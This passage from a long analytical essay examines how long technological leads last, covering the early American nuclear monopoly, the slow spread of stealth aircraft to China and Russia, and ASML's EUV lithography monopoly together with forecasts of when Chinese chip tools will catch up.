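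However, the arsenal was small partly because the United States had chosen not to build a larger one. It demobilized quickly after 1945 and did not keep bomb production on a war footing. Bas and Coe point out that when it rearmed after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War, it reached the strength it wanted in only two years. It could have done the same between 1946 and 1948. The critics are probably right that the United States could not have won quickly with the forces it had. Christiano's claim is harder to dismiss if it concerns a country that decides at the outset to exploit its lead.

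Historians emphasize different reasons why Truman did not prepare for such a war. Some stress the material risks, especially the danger to Western Europe. Others stress moral objections to an unprovoked attack that would have killed huge numbers of civilians. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with the two researchers, likewise attributes American restraint to ethical and political limits.

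Bas and Coe propose as a further reason that Truman thought he had time. In their model, two states, one of which has a new weapon, bargain over something both want, and either can start a war instead of accepting an offer. War harms both sides. In each period, the state without the weapon acquires it with probability λ. The leader's chance of winning a war is *p*₁₀ while it alone has the weapon and *p*₁₁ once both do. The leader is more likely to attack when λ(*p*₁₀ − *p*₁₁), the expected drop in its chance of winning if it waits one more period, is large compared with the combined harm of war to both sides.

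Suppose, hypothetically, that a Soviet bomb would have cut the American chance of victory from 80 percent to 50 percent. Waiting a year would then lower the expected chance of victory by 1.5 percentage points if the Soviets had a 5 percent chance of building a bomb that year, and by 15 points if they had a 50 percent chance. A leader who expects the danger to stay low for several years can put off both the war and the expense of preparing for it. The CIA gave Truman such a forecast, with little risk before 1950 and most of it in 1953 or later.

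On this account, the forecasting errors that made the Soviet test a shock may have helped prevent a war. The Soviets also had good reason to hide their progress, because accurate American forecasts might have provoked an attack shortly before the bomb was ready. Bas and Coe admit that their model cannot show whether Truman would have attacked if he had known when the bomb would be ready. The toll of a war alone may have been enough to stop him.

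Bas and Coe contrast Truman's case with the Musket Wars in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. Māori tribes on the northern coast got guns from European ships before tribes farther south did. The northern tribes knew that more ships would soon end their advantage, and they attacked while they still had it. By some estimates the wars, which lasted almost thirty years, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe read the attacks as an attempt to exploit a short monopoly before it ended. The northern tribes also had long-standing rivalries to settle, so the guns may have mattered mainly because they made those attacks easier.

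## Stealth aircraft in studies of military imitation

The Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in four years, but no rival flew a stealth aircraft until more than thirty years after the United States did. A stealth aircraft returns such weak radar echoes that air defenses detect it late or not at all. The long lead is surprising because a Soviet physicist had openly published much of the theory behind stealth. Some political scientists take stealth as evidence that modern weapons have become much harder to copy. Another explanation is that America's rivals had other priorities or ran out of money. Either way, Russia and China found ways to limit what American stealth aircraft could do, well before they had any of their own.

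### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. Engineers measure the strength of an aircraft's echo by its radar cross section, the size of a standard reflecting object that would return the same echo. Because the pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out on its way back, the returning power falls with the fourth power of the distance. The range at which a radar can detect an aircraft is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the aircraft's cross section. Halving the cross section shortens the range by only about a sixth, and shortening the range by nine-tenths requires a cross section 10,000 times smaller. According to Brow, most designers in the early 1970s did not believe they could reduce the cross section enough to matter, and put little effort into the problem.

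Stealth aircraft evade radar mainly through their shape. Some part of a curved fuselage always faces the radar and sends an echo straight back, but a flat panel tilted away from the radar reflects the pulse elsewhere, as a tilted mirror does with light. In 1974 engineers at Skunk Works, Lockheed's division for secret projects, began to design an aircraft made of flat panels. Coatings absorb part of the remaining energy and turn it into heat. Two German designers had already proposed an absorbent skin during the Second World War, made of plywood filled with carbon, sawdust and glue. Popular Science also describes concealing the jet engines inside the body.

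The edges where flat panels meet scatter radio waves in many directions. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to calculate this scattering in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), an article by the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli, dates the work to 1962. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* gives 1966, following the memoirs of Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works. American intelligence translated the work in 1971, and it became central to Lockheed's design. The Soviet authorities presumably let Ufimtsev publish because they saw no military value in his equations.

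### From Have Blue to the J-20

American stealth research began with little secrecy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered small contracts to several companies, and Lockheed's Skunk Works almost missed the competition. After Lockheed won in April 1976, the government classified the program and would not admit it existed. A small demonstrator called Have Blue first flew in December 1977. The F-117, the attack aircraft that grew out of it, entered service in October 1983, although Gillis's article in The Diplomat gives 1987. The government did not unveil the aircraft until November 1988.

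Brow quotes a Lockheed engineer who explained that secrecy was meant partly to keep rivals from learning that anyone had solved the problem. That secret was out long before 1988, because President Jimmy Carter's administration announced in 1980, an election year, that it had a promising stealth program. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* describes the dispute that followed, in which Senator John Tower accused the administration of timing the news for political gain. From then on, Soviet leaders knew that the Americans expected stealth to work, but not how weak their aircraft's radar echoes had become.

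The F-117 first saw combat in Panama in 1989, against almost no air defenses. Its first real test was the 1991 war with Iraq, when F-117s made up 2.5 percent of the attacking force and struck 31 percent of the first day's targets. Wavell Room's *Moscow's Perspectives on the Evolution of US Stealth Technology* (2019) reports that the F-117s sent to Baghdad in the first strikes had no support from radar-jamming aircraft.

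China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, and Russia in 2002. Russia's Su-57 first flew in January 2010 and China's J-20 in January 2011. Government Executive's *As China Shows Off J-20 Stealth Fighter, A Bit of Context* (2016) reports the J-20's public debut at an airshow in November 2016. China put the J-20 into service in 2017, and the Russian air force received its first production Su-57 in December 2020.

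The table also counts from 2005, when the American F-22 entered service. The F-22 is a fairer standard than the F-117, a slow bomber that could not fight other aircraft.

| Lead | To China's J-20 | To Russia's Su-57 |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of Have Blue to rival's first flight | 33 years | 32 years |
| F-117 in service to rival in service | 34 years | 37 years |
| F-22 in service to rival in service | 12 years | 15 years |
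| Start of rival's program to rival in service | About 20 years | About 18 years |
| F-22 in service to comparable performance | Probably more than 20 years | Probably more than 20 years |

The last row is the least certain, because the true radar cross sections are secret and most published judgments come from the American side. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion article, suggests that the J-20's cross section may be as large as that of the Super Hornet, an American fighter that is not a true stealth aircraft. It also estimates that American stealth fighters, the F-22 and the newer F-35, would outnumber J-20s four to one in a Pacific war, and says the United States has more F-35s than the world has of every other comparable type. Russia has built far fewer Su-57s than China has J-20s.

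The American lead in stealth bombers has not ended, so its full length is unknown. China has not deployed its planned H-20, and according to Asia Times, the American B-2 has had no equivalent for 27 years.

### Why complexity might slow imitation

The best-known explanation for the long lead comes from Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They argue that copying is cheap only if the copier's existing industry can use what it learns and the leader's knowledge spreads easily. In their view, weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that neither condition now holds. They were replying to many scholars of international relations who had assumed that countries behind the leader can catch up cheaply by using its research and avoiding its mistakes.

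A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part may interfere with another, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. A machine with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Software has grown too, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

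Stealth also leaves little room for error. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's low radar cross section. The F-117's flat panels made it so unstable that it could fly only with software that corrected its controls many times a second. That software built on more than twenty years of earlier work.

Stolen documents help less when the thief lacks the tools to use them. The Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. A single defector is also less useful than before. Samuel Stölzel, a kiln master, could bring Vienna much of what it needed to make porcelain because he understood most of the process. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and each knew only a small part of it.

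Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. The United States ended F-22 production in 2011, and a 2017 study estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion. That figure overstates the value of the lost skill because it includes ordinary expenses such as factory space and tooling. A material used in American nuclear warheads is a better example. When the government needed more of it, few records survived and almost all the experts had retired or left. Making it again took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

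### Germany's answer to the Dreadnought

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing China with Germany before the First World War. In December 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a fast battleship with turbine engines and a main armament of only heavy guns. It made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own.

Germany was poorly placed to respond. It had been building major warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had known of the new type of ship since 1903 but kept designing older types until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval program, had obstructed research on turbines because he feared losing political support if ships became more expensive.

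Germany nevertheless commissioned its first ship of this type, the Nassau, in October 1909, less than three years after the Dreadnought. This first copy still used piston engines, but by 1910–11 German companies were making turbines as good as British ones, and six inches of armor from the steelmaker Krupp stopped shells about as well as eight inches of British plate. German gunnery also caught up. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, by Gilli and Gilli's count.

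"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" attributes Germany's success in matching British battleships before the First World War to skills that moved easily between industries. Krupp applied its knowledge of steel to warships, and German chemical companies supplied better propellants for the guns. A stealth fighter, however, needs skills and machines that hardly any civilian company has.

### Chinese fighters and engines

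China had advantages that Germany lacked. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 lost over Serbia, hired engineers who had worked for Western companies, and built Russian fighters under license.

The J-20 still fell short of the F-22 in several ways when Gilli and Gilli wrote. It has small extra wings near the nose, which help stabilize it but strengthen its radar echo from the front. Its sides and rear are also easier to detect. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, yet the engine it intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the J-20 entered service with an older, weaker one. China's copy of the Russian Su-27, a much simpler aircraft, also had engine trouble. At one point its Chinese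 engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Russian original. Production J-20s have since moved to improved Chinese engines, so the engine evidence is out of date.

Copying saved China only a modest amount of money. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100–120 million for each J-20, against about $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, though their own figures give 16 to 30 percent. China saved no time, since both fighters took about twenty years from the start of the program to enter service.

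The same comparison also suggests that leads may instead have grown because every advanced weapon now takes longer to develop, for leaders and followers alike. The Soviet Union took four years to build an atomic bomb once it made an all-out effort, and the United States had taken slightly less than three. Germany needed about three years to answer a ship that Britain had designed and built in about two. In all three cases the copier took at least as long as the inventor. If longer development times explain the longer leads, copying has not become harder relative to inventing, and a technology that the leader can develop quickly might still spread quickly.

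### The replies

Robert Farley, a scholar of military affairs, discussed Gilli and Gilli's argument in *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (The Diplomat, 2019). He wrote that if they are right, the first country to develop a weapon may now keep its advantage longer than before, and theories that expect rising powers to catch up smoothly need revision. But he also objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of every other country.

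The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that a second-best stealth aircraft may be worth little, because a small flaw can let an enemy detect it. They stressed how slowly stealth had spread despite published theory, a captured aircraft and years of espionage. Their point about flaws is a good reason to consider parity as well as first copies, but it applies mainly to a fight with the United States. China can gain a lot elsewhere from a less perfect aircraft. Wong argues in *China's Copycat Fighter* that the value of China's newer J-35 lies in exports to countries that want a stealth fighter that is good enough, cheaper than the F-35 and free of American conditions.

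The debate also continued in *International Security*, which had published the original article. In *Correspondence* (2019), Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the Gillis, who responded in the same exchange. The article had quoted Horowitz as an example of the view that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. His broader position, according to a summary of one of his talks by NSI (2020), is that the main obstacles to adopting military innovations are often organizational rather than financial or technological. On that view, a country might build a good stealth fighter and still not know how to use it well.

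A recent American assessment of China fits Horowitz's position. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports a US Air Force analysis which found that China credits American success to advanced technology. According to the analysis, the key was treating stealth as one part of a wider air campaign. The Air Force has an interest in that conclusion, but Brow gives it some support by crediting the results of the 1991 war to the combination of stealth and precision-guided bombs.

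The comparison with Germany also has a weakness. Gilli and Gilli argue that China should have found copying easier because its economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 percent between 1890 and 1916. These growth figures don't show where each country started. Germany already had some of the best steel and chemical companies in the world when it set out to match the Dreadnought. China in the late 1990s was a poor country that had mostly built combat aircraft to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Going from those to a stealth fighter in twenty years could equally count as fast. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, warned that although the Soviet Union had never matched American military technology, China might.

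Japan's case is harder to dismiss, because the country was rich, led the world in several high-technology industries and had American help. Its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much. Japan built few combat aircraft, so small production runs explain some of the cost, but the case still suggests that wealth and access to designs are not enough for successful imitation.

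### Did the rivals try?

America's rivals may have been slow to copy stealth aircraft mainly because they were not trying to. Brow argues that the Soviet Union had the science and industry to build them but chose to invest in air defense instead. Soviet engineers understood the theory. In a 1984 assessment quoted by Wavell Room, the CIA judged their grasp of it comparable to that of the Americans. One of these engineers, Stepanov, published a book called *Antiradar Camouflage*, with a chapter on reducing radar echoes.

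Brow's evidence about Soviet industry is weaker. He relies on an index of population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. The Soviet Union scored 0.16 to 0.17 in the 1980s, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for the United States. But a country can produce a lot of steel and still be unable to write flight software or to machine parts precisely enough. China outscored the United States in 2007, when it could not yet make a reliable modern fighter engine.

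The Soviet Union had probably begun trying to develop stealth aircraft by the late 1980s. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times published a report that American satellites had photographed what some analysts believed was a Soviet stealth prototype. No such aircraft entered service, so the analysts may have been wrong. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* describes a 1988 memo in which the CIA said the Soviets had started a stealth program. Soviet writers on stealth were studying the Western press closely, and 40 percent of their references to it were to one journalist, Bill Sweetman.

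In September 1991, after the war with Iraq, the Soviet defense minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, said publicly that the United States was far ahead in stealth and that his country had to speed up its research. The Soviet Union's collapse three months later stalled the work, and by 2007 Russia's score on Brow's index had fallen to 0.03. Russia's 37-year delay is therefore weak evidence of how long a determined and solvent rival would have needed.

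China had no stealth fighter program for about the first 15 of the 34 years between the F-117's entry into service and the J-20's, and it spent the remaining 20 or so trying to build one. The years without a program explain a large part of the American lead, just as slow contact explains much of China's lead in silk. But 20 years is still five times as long as the Soviet Union needed for the atomic bomb, even though the Chinese effort was well funded and helped by espionage on a huge scale. The complexity of stealth aircraft, China's late start in aviation, or both must explain why the effort took so long, but one case is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

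### Countered before it was copied

Brow dates the end of America's "universal advantage" in stealth to 2002, fifteen years before any rival had a stealth fighter in service. He means that stealth could still help against weaker countries but no longer decided the outcome against Russia or China. He attributes this change to layered defenses designed to keep American forces out of a region. Stealth fighters need runways and refueling aircraft within reach, and missiles can attack both even if radar never detects the fighters in the air.

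The 2002 date is approximate. Brow chose it because a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, published its first papers on such defenses that year. The papers indicate when Americans were concerned about the problem, but the defenses improved over many years. By Brow's date, the advantage over all rivals lasted 19 years from the F-117's entry into service, compared with 34 years for the monopoly.

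Before 2002, air defenses had brought down a stealth aircraft only once. On the night of 27 March 1999, a Serbian missile crew used an old Soviet P-18 radar to detect an F-117 less than 30 kilometers away. The P-18 uses waves about two meters long, similar in size to parts of the aircraft, such as its tail. Shaping an aircraft to avoid detection works less well against such waves, but they give only a rough position. To aim a missile, the crew also needed a more precise radar with shorter waves, the kind the F-117 was designed to defeat. They switched that radar on in short bursts to keep NATO aircraft from finding and attacking it. Two attempts failed. On the third, with the F-117 only 13 kilometers away, they launched two missiles, and one exploded close enough to bring it down. Poor American planning helped the crew, since F-117s had been flying the same routes for days.

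Russian officers have often cited the incident as proof that their radars can defeat stealth. Wavell Room argues that they exaggerate. Modern long-wave radars may detect an F-22 or F-35 from far away, but the defenders still have to track it with a short-wave radar before they can hit it. The B-2 bomber has no tail and is hard to detect at long wavelengths as well.

Countering stealth has also been expensive. In 1987 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, claimed that American bombers of all kinds had forced the Soviet Union to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on air defense. Yet two years earlier the CIA had judged that those defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade.

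Russian air defenses may still be vulnerable to some stealth weapons. In April 2018, American bombers launched 19 stealthy cruise missiles at a heavily defended research center near Damascus. Russia claimed that Syria's Soviet- and Russian-built defenses had shot down most of the missiles fired at the country that night, but the wreckage it later displayed did not appear to include any of the 19. Syria did not have Russia's best equipment, so the attack is a poor guide to how a stealth aircraft would fare over Moscow. But it suggests that the counter to stealth was still incomplete sixteen years after Brow's date, and that America's advantage shrank gradually and by different amounts against different opponents.

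## Extreme ultraviolet lithography, a monopoly still in force

The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a method of printing chips. It became the sole maker of EUV machines when two Japanese competitors gave up, and governments have since used its position to slow China down. Russia and China learned to limit the effectiveness of stealth aircraft before they could build their own, but nobody has yet found a comparable way around EUV. Because the monopoly has not ended, estimates of how long it will last depend on China's progress so far and on forecasts.

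### From tin droplets to chips

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a material that reacts to light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The older generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, or billionths of a meter. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, which forced ASML to redesign the machine completely. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes the redesigned machine part by part.

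The machine makes its light by firing a powerful laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Each hit heats a droplet to about 200,000°C and turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light, and a curved mirror gathers it into a beam.

Air absorbs EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Some mirrors shape the beam and direct it at the mask, a plate that carries the pattern. Others shrink the reflected image and project it onto the wafer. Every mirror absorbs part of the light, so the source must be much brighter than the wafer alone would require.

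The mask and the wafer both move during the exposure. A robotic arm places the wafer on a stage that positions it to within a nanometer, about the width of four silicon atoms, and checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second. This precision matters because a chip has many layers, and each must line up with the one below.

Each machine needs more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI. ASML needs so many suppliers partly because the machine draws on several industries that have little else in common. Trumpf makes the laser, Cymer the light source and Carl Zeiss the mirrors, while the Dutch company VDL supplies the wafer stage. In ASML's newest model, which costs $350 million, the optical system alone has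 about 65,000 parts and takes a year to make.

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that most people who worked on the light source have no idea how the optics work. A rival therefore can't learn how the whole machine works from one defector.

ASML has also tied its main suppliers to itself. It bought Cymer in 2013 and owns nearly 25 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors. Its contracts bar core suppliers from providing EUV components to anyone else. A rival with a full set of drawings would still have to find or create another supplier able to make the mirrors.

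### How ASML came to be alone

American chipmakers and laboratories began commercial EUV development in 1997 through the EUV LLC consortium, and ASML joined two years later. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Daily Sabah, dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001. ASML shipped sample machines to customers in 2006 and a fuller prototype in 2010. Its first model for high-volume production followed in 2017. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC did not use EUV to make chips for sale until 2019.

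Nikon and Canon, the only other established makers of lithography machines, also tried to develop EUV but dropped out. The AI Futures Project attributes their failure to economics, since making EUV light was easier than building a machine that was profitable for its maker and its customers. ASML had to pay for well over a decade of work before it had a commercial product, and it could do so only because Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in it. Early demand was for tens of machines a year, so a second maker would probably have had to spend billions to share a small market.

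Unlike Meissen and Murano, ASML did not need much secrecy to become the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because the basic approach was public and its competitors understood it.

By late 2026, the monopoly had lasted seven years if counted from 2019, or twenty if counted from the prototype machines of 2006. For most of those twenty years, however, rivals had no proven product to copy.

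### Selling to everyone except China

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. In 2019 this pressure stopped ASML from delivering China's first EUV machine to SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. In December 2026, *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reported that an ASML list showed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China.

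The export ban protects a lead in making chips, which is different from ASML's lead in making the machines. If SMIC had received its machine in 2019, ASML would still have been the only company able to make one, but China could have printed the same chips as Taiwan. Export controls prevent China from catching up in chips by buying the machines, but they also give it a strong reason to build its own.

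China can still make fairly advanced chips with immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers can reach the 7 nm generation with these machines by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, but this raises costs and increases the share of faulty chips. Generation names no longer measure any one part of a chip, but smaller numbers mean denser, newer chips. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm ones.

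China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, partly to stockpile them before the rules tightened. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that since September 2024 the Dutch government has required export licences for two older immersion models that Washington previously controlled. A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would push allies to restrict DUV sales and servicing further. 凤凰网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, visiting Beijing in November 2026, said the Netherlands was trying to stop the bill.

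ASML argues that tighter controls would shorten its lead. According to 凤凰网, Fouquet said that a country with no hope of buying the technology would double or triple its own efforts, whereas sales of older machines keep China dependent. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made much the same argument about the MATCH Act. ASML has an obvious interest in this view, since it expected China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026.

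Developments in other parts of the chip equipment industry partly support ASML's argument. Nikkei Asia found that the combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers rose by 473 percent after 2019. Chipmakers that once had no reason to use inferior Chinese equipment now accept lost output to keep trying it, which gives the toolmakers the factory experience they lacked. But China had made EUV a national goal in 2015, before any ban, and people involved in its program told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed it for years. The controls probably made China try harder but also made the task harder.

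### China's machines at the end of 2026

China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Daily Sabah reports that former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers. Some recruits received identity cards in false names. Since 2019, China has offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk.

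The prototype makes EUV light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it in December 2025, so it does not yet count as a first copy. It fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. Its main weakness is its optics, because the team could not get mirrors like those from Zeiss. It also contains parts salvaged from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

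China is further ahead with the older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), another Reuters story, identified the toolmaker in July 2026 as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. The company had taken in teams from two earlier Chinese lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and planned to make about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 for leading chipmakers including SMIC.

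Those numbers are small, and the machines need further testing. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. Analysts at JPMorgan pointed out that a machine's value to a chip factory also depends on the share of good chips, how precisely the layers line up, how many wafers it prints an hour and whether it keeps working over thousands of runs. Aishengna has published no figures for any of these. SMEE's record is a reason for caution, since one Chinese chipmaker told a visitor that its SMEE machine had been in the factory for a year and still didn't work properly.

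In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a startup with roots at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source, which is only one part of a lithography machine. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it produces just over 15 watts and that 90 percent of its components are Chinese-made. Commercial machines use sources of about 250 watts or more. The photoresist needs a certain amount of light, so with the same optics each exposure would take about 17 times as long with a 15-watt source as with a 250-watt one. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies long-term stability as the other main obstacle.

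Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that China may be making such announcements to persuade the United States and its allies that restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, pointed out that state-funded projects need to show results. Ahn said a Chinese DUV machine had attracted attention a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

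### Forecasts with different finish lines

The AI Futures Project has published the most explicit forecast of when China will catch up. The project estimates when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, making 7 nm chips with immersion DUV and 5 nm or better chips with EUV. It uses ASML's history as a base rate in two ways.

The first method compares whole industries. Commercial EUV development began in 1997 and led to commercial 5 nm chips 23 years later, in 2020. China's effort began either in 2015, when the government adopted EUV as a goal, or around 2021, when companies started serious work. At the same pace, China would produce commercial 5 nm chips in 2038 or around 2044. The second method compares products. The project judges the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 to be roughly equal to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Commercial 5 nm production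 followed those machines by 12 to 14 years, and the same interval would bring China to that stage between 2037 and 2039.

For 7 nm immersion DUV, the industry method gives 2032 to 2038 and the product method 2033 to 2036. The project therefore suggests the late 2030s as the starting point for EUV forecasts and the mid-2030s for DUV forecasts.

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS studied patents on light sources and lasers. According to TNW, they concluded that China was about where ASML had been in 2004 and would not have a viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade. They expected it to manufacture immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030.

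| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project | The prototype makes working chips | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Patel | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Patel | Fully domestic DUV machines | By 2030 |
| UBS | Volume manufacturing of immersion DUV machines | About 2028 to 2031 |
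| UBS | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | After about 2036 |
| Korean experts | A viable EUV machine | Probably after 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production with immersion DUV | 2032 to 2038 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 5 nm production with EUV | 2037 to 2044 |

Patel's date for EUV is compatible with that of the AI Futures Project, though it looks much more optimistic. ASML had machines that could count as pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. The company took two to four years to get from its demonstration machines to the fuller prototype of 2010. At the same pace, China would have a comparable prototype between 2027 and 2029, slightly before Patel's deadline. Someone could correctly say in 2030 that China had an EUV machine, while its chipmakers might still have to wait most of a decade to use one profitably.

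Fouquet's estimate is the hardest to interpret. In 2024 he suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind. 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports that he gave the same range for China's advanced chip technology in November 2026. The article's headline treats this as the time China still needs to catch up, which would mean 2036 to 2041. But taken literally, his estimate puts China where the leaders were between 2011 and 2016, only three to eight years before they used EUV commercially. At the leaders' pace, China would do the same between 2029 and 2034.

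A senior Zeiss manager also put the gap at about 15 years, according to FinanzNachrichten's *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026). Both men work for companies that profit from the monopoly, and neither figure is tied to a defined milestone.

### The DUV forecast after July 2026

The AI Futures Project published its forecast in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. The forecast was about large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips, and a plan to deliver five machines that need more testing falls far short of that. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless presented the new machines as an embarrassment for the forecasters.

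The forecast had also allowed for machines like these. The AI Futures Project cited an earlier report that Yuliangsheng, whose team later joined Aishengna, was aiming to mass-produce a less advanced immersion machine in 2027. The project judged that this machine would probably resemble one ASML introduced in 2009. ASML took six more years to sell a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began commercial production at 7 nm three years later.

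If Aishengna's machines are as good as ASML's were in 2009, China reached that level in 2026 instead of 2027. Adding six to nine years gives 2032 to 2035, only a year earlier than the original product forecast. If the machines are worse, the forecast may not need to change.

The news weakens the industry method more, because that method treated SMEE's slow progress since 2002 as representative of all of China. A company founded in 2023 has overtaken SMEE by combining its staff with a competitor's, so 2038, the late end of the range, looks less likely than it did in June. UBS's forecast of volume manufacturing by about 2031 looks reasonable so far. Orders from SMIC for a second and third batch would be better evidence than another announcement, because they would suggest that the first machines worked well enough to use.

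### What one company's history can predict

Both of the AI Futures Project's methods assume that China will develop EUV exactly as fast as ASML and its partners did. The product method places China's 2025 prototype 17 to 19 years behind ASML's equivalents, so it puts China's commercial production 17 to 19 years behind too. The industry method gives a lead of 18 to 24 years, which is the difference between the starting dates. These ranges reflect uncertainty about where China stands or when it began, but leave out the chance that it will move faster or slower than ASML did.

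ASML is also the only company that has produced a commercial EUV machine. One reader replied to the AI Futures Project that with a single case, the latest possible date should be "never". The objection is fair, because Nikon and Canon were experienced lithography companies and both failed, which makes the success rate one in three. But Nikon and Canon could give up when EUV looked unprofitable, while the Chinese government wants the machine even if it loses money. China also knows that a commercial machine is possible, which Nikon and Canon did not.

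ASML's history may overstate how long a follower would need, especially for DUV. ASML sold a machine capable of 7 nm in 2015, but TSMC did not begin commercial production at 7 nm until 2018. Much of the 27 to 30 years in the industry calculation went into older generations of chips that customers wanted at the time. A follower that already knows it needs 7 nm may be able to skip some of those steps.

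With the atomic bomb, the Dreadnought and the stealth fighter, the copier took about as long as the inventor or slightly longer, which gives some support to the assumption of equal speed. But the CIA also based its forecasts of the Soviet bomb on the leader's timetable, and it predicted too late a date, partly because its analysts had underestimated how much progress the Soviets had already made. Outsiders could easily make the same mistake about a secret laboratory in Shenzhen.

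### Shortcuts and obstacles

China can avoid some of ASML's dead ends. ASML first tried to make EUV light with liquid xenon and later switched to tin, and decades of published research now describe that choice. This saves Chinese engineers time, but they still have to hit 50,000 tin droplets a second with a laser and keep the debris off the mirrors.

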